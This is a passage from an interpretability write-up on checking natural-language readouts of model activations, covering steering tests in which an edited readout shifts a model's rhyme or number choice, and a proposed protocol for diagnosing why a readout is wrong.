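A stronger test checks whether the content of a readout affects the target model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The NLA's readout at the line break suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the readout, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor R and added the difference to the model's activation h at the line break:

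Δ = R(edited readout) − R(original readout)

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, the model stopped using "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

A failure here doesn't prove that the readout was false. The plan may be spread over several tokens or matter most at another layer. Replacing the whole activation with a reconstruction from the edited readout had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5. For that model, the researchers used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

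The rabbit experiment may work only because the edit promotes the word "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the readout and steered with the difference. The model then gave more odd numbers than it did with a random steering vector. But its original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

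Successful steering is also weaker evidence for the readout than it looks, because Δ depends only on the two texts. Someone could write a description of a rabbit poem without using any activation, edit it in the same way, and probably get a similar vector. The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn the edit into a direction that affects the model. A useful further control would be to add the same vector at tokens whose readouts don't mention a rabbit. If the rhyme changed just as often, the steering would provide little evidence about whether the original readout was right.

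### A proposed test for the cause of a false readout

These controls show whether a readout depends on the activation, but not why it fails. The proposed protocol below combines these controls with changes to the injection. It is not an established test, and none of the studies above carried out all of it.

1. Choose a fact that differs between target models but not in the text, such as the secret word of a Taboo model, and give every model the same fixed reply. Use a linear probe to check that the activation contains the fact.
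2. Fix the question, the prompt and the number of samples. Record the probability the explainer gives to the correct answer with the right activation, with an activation from another model, and with no injection.
3. Repeat this at several injection scales and layers. Then use a linear map, fitted only to pairs of activations, to make the vector more natural for the layer that receives it. Apply every change to the swapped activations too.
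4. Choose the best setting on half of the examples and report the results on the other half.

The measure is the probability of the correct answer with the right activation minus its probability with a swapped one. Suppose the secret word is "moon", but the explainer usually answers "book".

| "Moon" with right and swapped activation, usual setting | With a more natural vector | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
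| 10% and 1% | 10% and 1% | the prior, which outweighs information the explainer has read |
| 1% and 1% | 40% and 1% | off-distribution input |
| 1% and 1% | 1% and 1% | undecided |

In the first row, the explainer's most common answer is the same with either activation, so counting only the top answers would hide that its output depends on which activation it receives. In the last row, the explainer may have had too little training in describing such vectors, or the changes may all have failed to correct the mismatch. Training the explainer on more vectors of the same kind could help separate these possibilities.

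Researchers have to vary scale and naturalness separately because the scale that works best is often unnatural. If a longer vector gives better readouts while moving further from natural activations, the improvement is evidence about signal strength, not naturalness. The map must not be trained on labeled answers, because it could then act as an instruction to the explainer. It could also erase the fact being read out, so researchers should probe the mapped vectors for that fact before interpreting a failure.
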